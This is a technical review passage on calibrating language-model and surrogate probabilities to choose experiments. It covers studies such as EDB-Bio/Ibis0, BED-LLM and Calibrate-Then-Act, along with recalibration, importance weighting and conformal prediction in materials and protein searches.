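A language model can read a description of an experiment that nobody has run and state how likely it is to succeed. Unlike the models in the previous section, it does not first need to be fitted to measurements of similar materials or reactions. In the tests so far, these probabilities have been most useful when a separate program used them to calculate which experiment to run. Models that picked an experiment directly mostly did worse, often by a wide margin. It is less clear how well calibrated the probabilities must be, because the most relevant study used its selection rule only with a model trained for calibration.

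### Judging a hypothesis from related results

That study is by Igoe and colleagues at Edison Scientific, a company in San Francisco. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, takes hypotheses from three public collections of biological data. Tahoe records how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, DepMap records which genes cancer cells need to grow, and the GWAS Catalog lists links between genetic variants and human traits. Each hypothesis concerns one measurement, which the model doesn't see. The model reads up to 16 related results and states the probability that the hidden measurement supports the hypothesis.

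In one example, the hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence includes the effect of the same drug on the same gene in two other cell lines. Activity fell in lung cells and rose by a similar amount in skin cells. The other four results provide little help, so the evidence doesn't justify much confidence either way. (The hidden measurement did show an increase.)

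As the first section noted, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked such hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were too low. Some of this error may come from the benchmark's standard prompts, which don't mention that half the hypotheses are true. In the original data, only about 9% of Tahoe's measurements are significant, and the cells need the gene in only about 10% of DepMap's pairs of a gene and a cell line. Low probabilities would be sensible for hypotheses drawn at random from either source. The GWAS Catalog, by contrast, contains mostly positive findings, and Opus 5 did much better there, with a Brier score of 0.202 compared with 0.338 on Tahoe and 0.292 on DepMap. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their ranking worse.

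### Training on a proper scoring rule

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 96,000 hypotheses with known answers. They produced three versions, all called Ibis0. Two of them state a probability in words, one immediately and the other after written reasoning. If the model states a probability *p*, its reward is

$$r = 1-(p-\theta)^2$$

where $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it isn't. This is one minus the Brier score of a single forecast. The third version, the classifier, produces no text. Igoe and colleagues replaced its text output with a single number and trained it on the logarithmic score.

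The table compares the models before and after Platt scaling, the order-preserving correction described earlier. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.310 | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.260 | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
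| Claude Opus 5 | 0.239 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, after reasoning | 0.033 | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.032 | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.066 | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Platt scaling alone closes about three-quarters of the gap between Opus 5's Brier score and the classifier's. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the classifier's better ranking. Igoe and colleagues argue that this correction can't replace training because it requires labelled answers, but training requires far more of them. Ibis0 learned from 32,000 hypotheses per dataset, while each correction used about 1,000.

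When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two datasets and tested it on the third, it kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration but practically none of the improvement in ranking. They suggest that the calibration may have carried over because all three datasets have the same 50:50 balance. A laboratory where one hypothesis in ten is true couldn't count on the same result.

### Estimating information gain from two imagined results

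A program that chooses among 16 experiments by expected information gain has to predict each one's possible results and how each result would change the probability of the target hypothesis. The standard method simulates many results for every experiment. Igoe and colleagues simulate only two per experiment, using what they call a factored estimator.

It relies on the fact that each candidate experiment directly tests a hypothesis of its own, which they call the local hypothesis. If the target is whether a drug raises a gene's activity in stomach cells, for example, a candidate might test whether it does so in skin cells. For each candidate, the program does the following:

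1. It asks the classifier for *w*, the probability that the local hypothesis is true, given the evidence so far.
2. It asks a second language model, the simulator, to write one result that supports the local hypothesis and one that doesn't.
3. It adds each imagined result to the real evidence in turn and asks the classifier for the new probability of the target hypothesis. Call these $p^+$ and $p^-$.
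4. It compares the current entropy with the average entropy after the experiment:

$$\text{EIG} \approx h(p) - w\,h(p^+) - (1-w)\,h(p^-)$$

Here *p* is the current probability of the target and *h* is the entropy of a yes-or-no hypothesis. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.5 and the local hypothesis has a probability of 0.25. A supporting result would raise the target's probability to 0.8, and any other result would lower it to 0.4. The estimate is 1 − 0.25 × 0.722 − 0.75 × 0.971, or about 0.09 bits.

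Each candidate takes three calls to the classifier and two to the simulator, so choosing the first experiment from a pool of 16 takes 80 calls. Having a model name an experiment directly takes one call.

The simulator is another copy of Qwen3, trained on 180,000 real experiments and their results. In a check on new experiments, the classifier rated the simulator's supporting result as stronger evidence for the local hypothesis than its other result in 83% of cases. Igoe and colleagues also tried replacing the imagined results with real ones from the training data.

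### What "2.5 times" measures

The selection test used 512 new hypotheses from each dataset, each with 16 candidate experiments. For comparison, Igoe and colleagues gave four language models the hypothesis, the evidence so far and the list of candidates, and asked each model to name the experiment whose result would most change its belief.

The 2.5-fold advantage reported in the first section compares the estimator's first experiment, which gained 0.155 bits, with the best prompted model's, which gained 0.062. With real results instead of imagined ones, the estimator gained 0.131 bits. For a belief that starts at 50%, a gain of 0.155 bits is equivalent to moving to about 73%, and a gain of 0.062 bits to about 65%.

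Igoe and colleagues measured these gains for every method as the reduction in the classifier's uncertainty. The estimator used the same classifier to pick the experiments it expected to reduce that uncertainty most, but the prompted models had no access to it. Some of the estimator's advantage may therefore come from predicting the score well rather than from finding better experiments.

This matters more because the classifier overreacts to new results. Igoe and colleagues measured overreaction by comparing the change in a model's stated log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means they are too large. The classifier's slope was 0.41, so when it moves from 50% to 80%, the outcomes justify a move to only about 64%. The stated move counts as 0.28 bits, but the justified move is worth only 0.06 bits.

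If the classifier exaggerated every update by the same factor, correcting them would cut every method's gain more than fivefold but leave the ratio near 2.5. But a rule that selects for large updates will tend to pick the experiments whose updates the classifier exaggerates most. That would inflate the ratio, and the study doesn't report by how much.

The estimator only slightly beat prompted Opus 5 on the study's second measure, the number of experiments needed to reach a given belief in the true answer. This measure is better evidence than the bits because it counts updates in the wrong direction against a method. It still isn't a proper scoring rule, because overconfidence can improve the result. A model that is right 64% of the time puts an average probability of 0.54 on the true answer if it states 64%, and 0.58 if it states 80%. The Brier score of the classifier's belief after each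 experiment would avoid this problem.

The first-experiment advantage was largest on GWAS and DepMap, while on Tahoe the estimator and the best frontier model were statistically tied.

### The missing comparison

Igoe and colleagues conclude that calibration improved selection only when a program explicitly calculated the information gain. Their results cover three of the four combinations needed to test this:

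| Model | Names an experiment when prompted | Program calculates information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained for calibration | 0.062 bits at most | not tested |
| Ibis0 | no better than the others | 0.155 bits |

The bottom row suggests that calibration alone isn't enough, since Ibis0 chose no better than the other models when asked to name an experiment directly. But Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and the original Qwen3 were tested only with the direct prompt. The estimator was never run with their probabilities, so the estimator's advantage could come from calibration, from the classifier's better ranking, or from the explicit calculation alone. The bottom row also isn't a clean comparison, because the prompted Ibis0 was the version that answers immediately in words, while the estimator used the classifier.

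A direct test would run the estimator with Opus 5's probabilities, once as stated and once after Platt scaling. The correction would not change some choices. For example, a test that is right 80% of the time is more informative than one that is right 70% of the time, whatever the starting probability. But suppose one experiment would confirm a true hypothesis half the time and never confirm a false one. Another would refute a false hypothesis 55% of the time and never refute a true one. At a starting probability of 50%, the second is more informative (0.35 bits against 0.31). If the model wrongly states 20%, the first looks more informative (0.27 against 0.20). Opus 5's probabilities were too low, so it could make this kind of mistake.

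Probabilities stated in words are also coarse. The models that answered in words used fewer than 100 distinct values. When the immediate-answer version of Ibis0 received a new result, its stated probability stayed exactly the same 68% of the time, compared with 1% for the classifier. An estimator that relied on these stated probabilities might leave many of the 16 candidates tied at zero. The classifier could therefore be the better choice for the estimator, even though the immediate-answer version's updates were much closer to the right size, with a slope of 0.89.

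The classifier has its own inconsistencies. Its odds on the hypothesis were about 26% higher when the same strong result came first in the list of evidence rather than later. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear effect of order.

### An explicit rule for untrained models

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) did give an explicit rule to models without any calibration training. It used the games of 20 Questions mentioned earlier, with animals and things as targets as well as celebrities. After each answer, a program prompts the language model for a varied list of possible targets, removes those that conflict with earlier answers, and gives the rest equal probability. The model then proposes questions and states how likely each answer would be for each target. The program uses these probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain, then asks the question with the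 highest.

They tested six models on three categories of target, with 100 targets in each. The table averages the success rates over the 18 combinations.

| Who chooses the question | Average success |
|---|---|
| The model, directly | 30% |
| The model, after written reasoning | 40% |
| The model, from the list of questions the program would have scored | 39% |
| The program, using the model's raw beliefs about the targets | 27% |
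| The program, using the filtered beliefs | 71% |

The third and last rows use the same language model, filtered beliefs and procedure for proposing questions. They differ only in whether the model judges which question is most informative or the program calculates it, and calculating it nearly doubles the success rate. This is cleaner evidence for explicit calculation than the Ibis0 comparison. However, the six models, which include GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, all date from 2024, and newer models that reason at length may judge questions better.

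The fourth row shows that the same calculation can do harm if the beliefs are bad enough. Suppose the player already knows that the target is a man, but half the names on the model's list are women. "Is it a man?" then appears to be worth a full bit, and the program asks it again. (Bad beliefs could also spoil the final guess, so poor questions needn't account for the whole drop from 71% to 27%.)

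Filtering is an alternative to recalibration. Choudhury and colleagues found that the models were heavily overconfident about a few possible targets, so the program discards their probabilities for the targets and keeps only their probabilities for the answers, such as whether Hugh Laurie is European. A version that relied on the models' uncertainty about the targets succeeded in 42% of games on average. Choudhury and colleagues recommend using a model's uncertainty about whichever is simpler, the hypotheses or the results.

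Laboratory results may also be hard for a language model to predict. It can answer correctly whether Hugh Laurie is European, but may be poor at predicting how a drug will affect an unfamiliar cell line. The gain persisted, however, when a different language model answered the questions, so the predictions used to choose the questions didn't have to match the answers perfectly.

### Giving an agent the probabilities

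Another approach is to give the language model the probabilities and let it decide. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) first tested this with a simple puzzle in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. One of three boxes contains a prize, and the agent can guess a box or check one first. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount $\gamma$. The best policy is to guess as soon as one box has a probability above $\gamma$, and otherwise to check the most probable box. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent should guess immediately if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and check first if it is 0.8.

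Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of games when the prompt included the probabilities and the model could reason before acting. It did so in 20% of games with the probabilities but no reasoning, and in 23% with reasoning but no probabilities. The 23% isn't a fair baseline, because an agent that doesn't know the probabilities can follow the best policy only by luck. But the 94% result shows that even a small model can apply a simple decision rule if it is given the correct probabilities and can reason first.

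A second test required the model to estimate its own chance of success. The agent could answer a factual question from memory or look up documents first, which multiplied its reward by a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. Looking documents up is the better choice when

$$\gamma\,p_{\text{after}} \ge p_{\text{memory}}$$

where the two probabilities are the chances of answering correctly after a search and from memory. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was of answering from memory and corrected the figures with isotonic regression. This reduced the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. Yet when they added the corrected confidence to the prompt, the average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, or about 3.5%.

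Calibration may matter more here than the small gain suggests, because the 0.283 came from an agent that received no confidence figure, rather than an uncorrected one. We can roughly estimate the reward with uncorrected figures. The model answered 22.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 57.8% after looking up documents. If nearly all its calibration error was overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 84%. A search is worth at most 0.65 × 0.578 = 0.38, so an agent that applied the rule to the model's stated confidence would almost always answer from memory and earn an average reward of about 0.23.

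In this task, applying the right rule to badly calibrated probabilities would probably be worse than letting the agent decide without probabilities. Even assigning every question the same calibrated probability of 22.6% would give a reward of about 0.26.

In a third test, the agent had to load a data file without knowing its format. It could test parts of the format first or run its code and see whether it worked, and both carried a reward penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that always tested first, whatever the penalties. Ding and colleagues then gave the agent probabilities for each format, which a small separate network predicted from the file's name. The trained agent adjusted its behaviour to the penalties, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268, again an improvement of only about 3.5%. Both agents had learned from the same files, so the improvement came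 from stating the probabilities explicitly. The benefit shrank gradually as the predictions became less accurate, but noisy predictions still helped.

### When a correct belief doesn't lead to the right choice

A model can also have the right information and still act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small text maze with a key and a locked door. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. If $g(s,a)$ is the value of the situation that move *a* leads to from state *s*, the belief–action gap for the chosen move $a_t$ is

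$$R = \max_a \mathbb{E}_s[g(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_s[g(s,a_t)]$$

Both averages use the model's estimated beliefs about its current state. The gap is zero if the model makes the best move according to those beliefs, even if the beliefs are wrong.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. In situations the probes hadn't seen in training, they identified the model's position correctly 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

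More direct evidence comes from three examples in which the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

Ibis0's poor direct choices could have a similar cause. Its training rewarded it for stating accurate probabilities and never for choosing an experiment, so its choices didn't have to follow from its probabilities. A model trained to output only a probability may also handle an unfamiliar kind of question badly. Igoe and colleagues had to write a separate prompt for the selection test because some models kept giving probabilities when the original prompt was used to ask for a choice.

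Okcu and colleagues also measured when the maze model settled on a move, by interrupting its reasoning and forcing it to choose. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). If agents choose experiments in the same way, a probability that an agent writes next to its choice may have played no part in that choice. Using a program to calculate the choice from the stated probabilities ensures that they determine it.

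### Keeping the probabilities outside the language model

Some systems use a language model for ideas and leave the search or the probabilities to other software. *Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?* tested such a combination on a mathematical test function, giving every method the same number of trials. A language model that proposed all the trials did better than random search but substantially worse than a standard optimizer, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. Combining the language model with the optimizer gave the best average result. Results for both methods that used the language model varied widely over the five runs, so the combination's advantage is uncertain.

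Murphy's Model Discovery Agent, which looks for the equation behind a chemical reaction, separates the roles more strictly. The language model only proposes equations. For each equation *m*, the program calculates how well it predicts the data *D*, averaged over the plausible values of its constants $\theta$:

$$p(D\mid m)=\int p(D\mid m,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid m)\,d\theta$$

An equation flexible enough to fit almost any data spreads its probability over many possible results, so it gets a lower value than a simpler equation that fits equally well. Bayes' rule turns these values into a probability for each equation. The program uses these probabilities to choose the next experiment, so the language model doesn't need to provide confidence estimates.

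Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, show that a system can choose useful experiments without giving each hypothesis a probability. Language models propose several equations, and the program runs the experiment for which the equations' predictions differ most. Once refitting the best equation to resampled data gives similar enough results each time, the program switches to experiments that refine that equation. Kabra and colleagues report that the system needed between a fifth and a half as many experiments as the strongest competing methods.

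That reduction is as large as the one Igoe and colleagues report, but it also reflects differences in how the systems generate and refine hypotheses. The tests suited the method because their measurements had no noise. Without noise, the equation fully determines an experiment's result, so disagreement between the equations is a good guide to information gain. With noisy measurements, the program would also need to account for how large a disagreement must be for an experiment to detect it.

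Murphy compares the two systems on three example reactions, after 15 experiments each. Both found the right form of equation for the simplest reaction. On a reaction that also depended on temperature and an inhibitor, the Model Discovery Agent's prediction error was 0.033, within the pass mark of 0.05. LLM-AutoSciLab's error was 0.750, and its equation raised temperature to nearly the 26th power.

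In the third example, LLM-AutoSciLab did better, with an error of 0.018 compared with 0.115 for the Model Discovery Agent. The true reaction rate kept rising with concentration, but the Model Discovery Agent settled on an equation in which the rate levels off. This may illustrate a limit of its probabilities, which cover only the equations that the language model has proposed and can't correct for a missing one. Three examples are too few to establish which system is better.

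## How can probabilities be kept calibrated while the search changes the data?

Every recalibration method derives its correction from candidates the laboratory has already tested, then applies it to untested ones. This works if the two groups are alike, but in a search they usually aren't, because the acquisition rule selected the tested candidates for being promising or uncertain.

### Why the results so far can mislead

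Suppose a model gives each of 100 candidates an 80% chance of success and each of another 900 a 5% chance. The laboratory tests the first 100 and 80 succeed, so the model looks well calibrated for that group. Those results provide no evidence about whether the other 900 succeed 5% of the time or 10%, a difference of 45 successes.

A second problem is that the model fits the results it was trained on better than it will fit new ones. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, point out that in the extreme case of exact measurements, a Gaussian process reproduces every observed result with no uncertainty, so its coverage on those points is 100% however bad it is elsewhere. Leave-one-out predictions, which the Bayesian optimization studies used, avoid this but introduce other biases. Pion and Vazquez therefore define calibration relative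 to a stated distribution of inputs. A surrogate can be calibrated over a whole search space and still be badly wrong at the points a search will pick.

In *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2022) checked the surrogate's ranges on two test functions with 20 inputs. Coverage looked reasonable on a random part of the existing data but varied wildly at the points the search picked next.

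This problem is usually called *feedback covariate shift*, a term from *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The relationship between a candidate and its result stays the same, but earlier results determine which candidates come next. In ordinary covariate shift, the new candidates also differ from the old ones but don't depend on the old results.

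### Recalibrating inside the loop

Kang and colleagues simulated the problem on a pool of 30,000 crystals whose stability was already on record. Each search started with 500 random crystals and ran for 20 rounds. In each round, the program refitted a classifier, recalibrated it and picked the 250 crystals it predicted were most likely to be stable. When the program recalibrated on the most recent 30% of picks, its probabilities underestimated the number of stable crystals left in the pool by 76–80%.

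Those picks came from the top of the ranking, and the classifier had just trained on them. Training on them can by itself cause a large underestimate. A classifier gives low scores to nearly all the unstable crystals it trained on and high scores to nearly all the stable ones. Among those crystals, almost all with a score of 0.3 might be unstable, even if a fifth of the unseen crystals with the same score are stable.

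Three other sources of calibration data reduced the error to 13–25%: the random starting set, a random 10% of every batch, and *cross-fitting* over all the picks. In cross-fitting, the program scores each crystal with a classifier that didn't train on it. All three still gave biased forecasts of the number of hits in the next batch. Kang and colleagues conclude that calibrated probabilities require labels the loop did not choose. But cross-fitting reduced the error using mostly labels the loop did choose, so much of the original error probably came from reusing training data.

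Choosing part of each batch at random reduces the number of stable crystals found. Picking the most probable crystals found 3.7–3.8 times as many stable ones as picking at random. If a tenth of each batch is random, the search therefore finds about 0.1 × (1 − 1/3.75), or 7%, fewer stable crystals. The loss is smaller if the random picks replace the least promising ones in the batch.

### What each correction assumes

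Platt scaling changes a probability *p* to $p'$ by fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It assumes that this curve has the right shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that success rates never fall as scores rise, but it generally needs more labels because it fits a more flexible curve. Both methods also assume that the labelled cases are effectively a random sample of the candidates being judged.

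*Importance weighting* tries to make old labels resemble such a sample. It weights each labelled case by its likelihood in the new pool divided by its likelihood in the old data. Suppose a laboratory has labels for 80 oxides and 20 sulfides, and the new pool is half oxides and half sulfides. Each oxide then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each sulfide a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 20 sulfides carry half the total weight, so the estimate is noisier. The effective sample size, by the standard formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is 64 unweighted labels instead of 100.

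The method assumes that similar candidates behave the same way in the old data and in the pool, and that the old data include some of every kind of candidate in the pool. A search that always picks the highest-scoring candidates breaks the second assumption, because lower-scoring candidates have no chance of being picked. Choosing part of each batch at random gives them a chance.

*Label-shift* correction instead assumes that the share of successes has changed but that successes and failures each look the same as before. The program estimates the new share from the unlabelled candidates and rescales all the odds to match.

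Bui and colleagues estimate the calibration error of each untested candidate from the tested ones with similar predicted probabilities, then label the candidates with the largest estimated errors. They prove that the estimate converges to the true error as labels accumulate. This holds in practice only if tested and untested candidates with the same predicted probability succeed equally often. In the earlier example of a model that was calibrated for oxides but overconfident about sulfides, labels from oxides alone would give the wrong correction for sulfides.

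### Old calibration on new crystals

Kang and colleagues compared several of these corrections on their 8,000 new crystals, generated by substituting elements into known structures. They ran DFT on two random samples. They recorded six models' forecasts before they had any results from the first sample, and all eight models' forecasts before they had any from the second. Of the 1,984 crystals with results, 113 (5.7%) were stable. The models' overestimate of 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, mentioned earlier, is 16–39% of that rate.

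The bias might have come from a difference between the new DFT calculations and those behind the old data. To check, the team used the new procedure to recalculate 1,099 old crystals of similar chemistry. The share of stable crystals differed by 0.4 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 1.4), so the team attributes the bias to a change in the candidates. Repeating the calculations near the stability threshold from other starting structures raised the stable share by 0.7 points. That could explain at most part of the bias, leaving 0.2 to 1.6 points unexplained.

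The next table compares the corrections on the second random sample, which has 1,389 crystals. The team fixed each correction before seeing any of these results.

| Correction | Forecast minus true stable share, in points | Models whose 95% interval includes zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 to 2.0 | 0 of 8 |
| Label shift, no new labels | −2.5 to −0.7 | 1 of 8 |
| Importance weighting, no new labels | 0.3 to 1.4 | 5 of 8 |
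| Platt scaling on 595 random new labels | −0.9 to 0.8 | 8 of 8 |

Importance weighting could make little use of the old labels. A classifier could tell new crystals from old ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.975, so most of the old labels received very little weight. After weighting, the 10,774 old labels were equivalent to only about 550.

Label-shift correction overshot, possibly because it counted part of the drop in the share of stable crystals twice. The new pool may have had fewer stable crystals partly because its candidates looked less promising. The models' forecasts already reflected much of that difference, averaging 7–8% compared with a stable share of 15.5% in the old data, but the correction attributed the whole drop to label shift.

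The advantage of new labels over weighting is less certain than the table suggests. When the two were compared directly, the size of the remaining error did not differ significantly for any model. For six models, weighting reduced the error significantly but new labels did not, because 595 labels add some noise.

In an earlier test, Kang and colleagues calibrated 25 models on the first two rounds of the old benchmark and applied them to the last two. Weighting raised the typical calibration error from 2.5 points to 3.7.

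### How many labels a correction needs

If 16 of 20 random candidates succeed, the observed frequency is 0.8, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/20}$, or about 0.09. The true frequency could plausibly be from 0.58 to 0.92. Halving the standard error takes 80 labels in total. Checking ten probability levels with only the rough precision of 20 labels each takes 200 labels.

Small samples are even less useful when successes are rare. If 5.7% of candidates are stable, 25 candidates labeled at random will include 1.4 stable ones on average, and none 23% of the time.

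The point at which a correction starts to help follows from comparing two errors. If the forecasts are off by *b* on average, leaving them alone costs a squared error of $b^2$. Correcting the average with *n* random labels replaces this with sampling error, which is about $v/n$, where *v* is the variance of the gap between outcome and forecast. The correction therefore helps, on average, if

$$n > \frac{v}{b^2}$$

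For small biases, *v* is close to the Brier score, which was 0.024 to 0.039 in the second sample. With a Brier score of 0.03, the break-even number is 300 labels for a bias of 1 point and about 130 for a bias of 1.5 points.

The measured errors are consistent with this. Kang and colleagues drew random subsets of the first sample's labels, shifted each model's forecasts to match, and tested the shifted forecasts on the second sample.

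| Random labels | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error in the stable share, in points (range over eight models) | 1.0–2.0 | 2.2–3.1 | 1.6–1.9 | 1.1–1.6 | 0.6–1.2 | 0.3–0.9 |

Correcting the forecast with 25 labels made it worse in 58–83% of the draws. *Shrinkage*, which applies only part of the measured correction when labels are few, lowered this to 20–42% and brought the median error down to 0.7–1.5 points, slightly better than no correction. The version tested assumes beforehand that the log-odds are unlikely to be off by much more than 0.5. By a rough calculation, it applies about a sixth of the measured correction with 25 labels and 60% with 200. Shrinkage therefore makes a small sample fairly safe to use, although the chance of making forecasts worse with 25 labels is still substantial.

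### When calibration labels repay their cost

Each calibration label uses one experiment from the same budget as the search. If each of *m* labels means *k* fewer hits, and recalibration adds $\Delta$ net hits for each later candidate, the gain makes up for the lost hits after $mk/\Delta$ candidates.

The calibrated cut-off described earlier is a favourable case. When each attempt counted as a loss of 0.7 of a hit, the cut-off gained a median of 12.8 net hits per 1,000 candidates, and 200 labels were enough to fit it. If each DFT calculation counts as a loss of a twentieth of a hit, the labels use up 10 hits, which the cut-off recovers after about 780 candidates. The actual loss is smaller, because about 31 of the 200 crystals will turn out to be stable and the laboratory can go on to make them.

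Removing the bias of one or two points on the new crystals is worth much less. Suppose a model overstates every candidate's odds by 60%, which would cause a bias of roughly that size, and each attempt uses resources worth half a hit. The laboratory should then attempt only candidates with a chance above 50%, but a stated chance of 50% is really 38%. It therefore wrongly attempts candidates whose true chance is between 38% and 50%, and loses about 0.06 hits on each. If 1% of candidates fall in that band, the loss is 0.6 hits per 1,000 candidates. At that rate, it would take about 17,000 candidates before correcting the bias made up for the resources used on the same 200 labels, and the pool had only 8,000. The labels would need another benefit to be worthwhile, such as a more reliable estimate of how many hits the campaign will deliver.

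In a small laboratory, random calibration experiments may never lead to enough extra hits to make up for those lost by running them. Suppose the budget is 50 experiments, random candidates succeed 10% of the time and the model's top candidates succeed 37% of the time. Spending the whole budget on top candidates gives 18.5 hits on average. Spending 20 experiments on random calibration labels and 30 on top candidates gives 13.1. If the laboratory tests the highest-ranked candidates, Platt scaling can't recover any of the difference, because it doesn't change the order. Random results could still help by improving the model's ranking, but that benefit wouldn't come from calibration. Many searches begin with some random experiments anyway, and those can serve as calibration labels without any extra experiments.

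### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns the errors of any model into ranges with guaranteed average coverage. In its simplest form, the laboratory sets aside labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on and sorts the model's errors on them by size. With 19 cases, the range for 90% coverage extends above and below a new prediction by the 18th smallest error. If the new case is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the other 19, so it is among the lowest 18 at least 90% of the time. With fewer than nine cases, no finite range has this guarantee.

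The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, but only if the new case resembles the calibration cases. Kang and colleagues used a related method to try to keep 90% of the stable crystals while discarding unpromising ones. A threshold set on old data kept only 74–85% of the stable crystals in the second new sample, while one set on the 595 new labels kept 88–95%.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, and this set contained only 32 stable crystals. The team also tried a stricter threshold, designed to keep 90% of stable crystals for at least nine calibration sets in ten. It sent 21–64% of all candidates on to the next stage, compared with 13–27% for the ordinary threshold.

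Fannjiang and colleagues extended the method to candidates that a model has designed. They weight each labelled case by its likelihood under the design procedure divided by its likelihood under the original sampling. Because the design procedure depends on the labelled data, they calculate each weight as if the new candidate had replaced that case in the data. The proof assumes that the original data are a random sample, that both likelihoods are known, and that the original sampling could have produced any candidate the design procedure might propose.

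The ranges become very wide when a design is far from the data. In a simplified version with fixed weights, suppose 99 calibration cases have a weight of 1 each, and the search is 12 times as likely as the original sampling to propose the new candidate. The candidate then has a weight of 12, which is 12/111, or 10.8%, of the total. This exceeds the 10% of cases that a 90% range may miss, so the range is infinite.

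In tests on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, coverage was close to the 90% target and never above 92.4%. But with only 96 labelled variants and a design procedure that strongly favoured high predictions, many ranges spanned every brightness in the data. For proteins in the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, more than 17% of the most aggressively designed sequences had infinite ranges. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using the widths of the ranges to decide how far from the data to design. For red fluorescence, designing more aggressively beyond a certain point made a protein's whole range less likely to lie above a known parent protein's brightness.

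That method covers one round of design from a random sample. Stanton and colleagues used it in a search that runs over repeated rounds, and they acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applies once the search has collected its own data. They also lack exact likelihoods, so they train a classifier to distinguish the search's proposals from the existing data and convert its output into weights. The acquisition rule then favours regions where the ranges should be reliable.

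On the two functions with 20 inputs, coverage at the points the search picked stayed close to its target. The search had much better coverage than ordinary Bayesian optimization but needed about as many experiments. In two further tests, it found better results than rival methods, even though its surrogate wrongly assumed constant noise. The rival methods modelled the noise correctly but had to repeat each measurement to do so, which used up part of their measurement budget.

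Another approach corrects the ranges after every result and needs no assumption about how the search picks candidates. In a simple form of *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the margin $m_t$ added to a prediction changes by

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \gamma\,(\text{miss}_t - \delta)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the result fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, $\delta$ is the intended share of misses and $\gamma$ is a step size. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a miss widens the margin by $0.9\gamma$ and any other result narrows it by $0.1\gamma$, so the changes balance when one result in ten is a miss. Adding up the changes over *T* results shows that the observed share of misses differs from $\delta$ by exactly $(m_{T+1}-m_1)/(\gamma T)$. If the margin ends three steps from where it began, the gap is 0.3 percentage points after 1,000 results but 6 points after 50.

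*Coverage You Can Steer* (Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a search for neural-network designs that fit on small devices. The search program skips a design if the upper end of its predicted range falls below a threshold. Coverage stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of every requested level, and the program skipped 25–50% of the training runs with no measured loss in quality. A filter that recalibrated only periodically covered too much or too little, and in one test it discarded the best design.

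They also used the upper end of the range to choose what to test next. In one setting, with three runs, this beat random search at every budget up to 1,000 trials. Most of the gain came from adding any fixed margin to the predictions, and adjusting the margin after each result added only a little more.

The long-run guarantee also holds only on average over the designs the search evaluated, so it doesn't cover designs the search skipped. Errors can cancel out in that average. When the search built networks layer by layer, the ranges were too wide for shallow networks and too narrow for deep ones, until Brandimarte and colleagues gave each depth its own margin.

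### Why errors on a shortlist come together

Even if each probability is right, the total number of hits can be much less certain than it looks. Suppose a shortlist has 100 candidates, each with a 90% chance of success. If their results are independent, the number of hits has a standard deviation of 3. If the list instead consists of 20 families of five, and the members of each family succeed or fail together, the expected number is still 90, but the standard deviation is 6.7.

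The shortlist that Kang and colleagues drew from ORB-v3's ranking is an example. ORB-v3's probabilities added up to a forecast of 99.9 stable crystals out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 98 were stable. Missing by about two makes little practical difference, but if the forecast was right and the results were independent, two or more crystals would be unstable only about 0.5% of the time.

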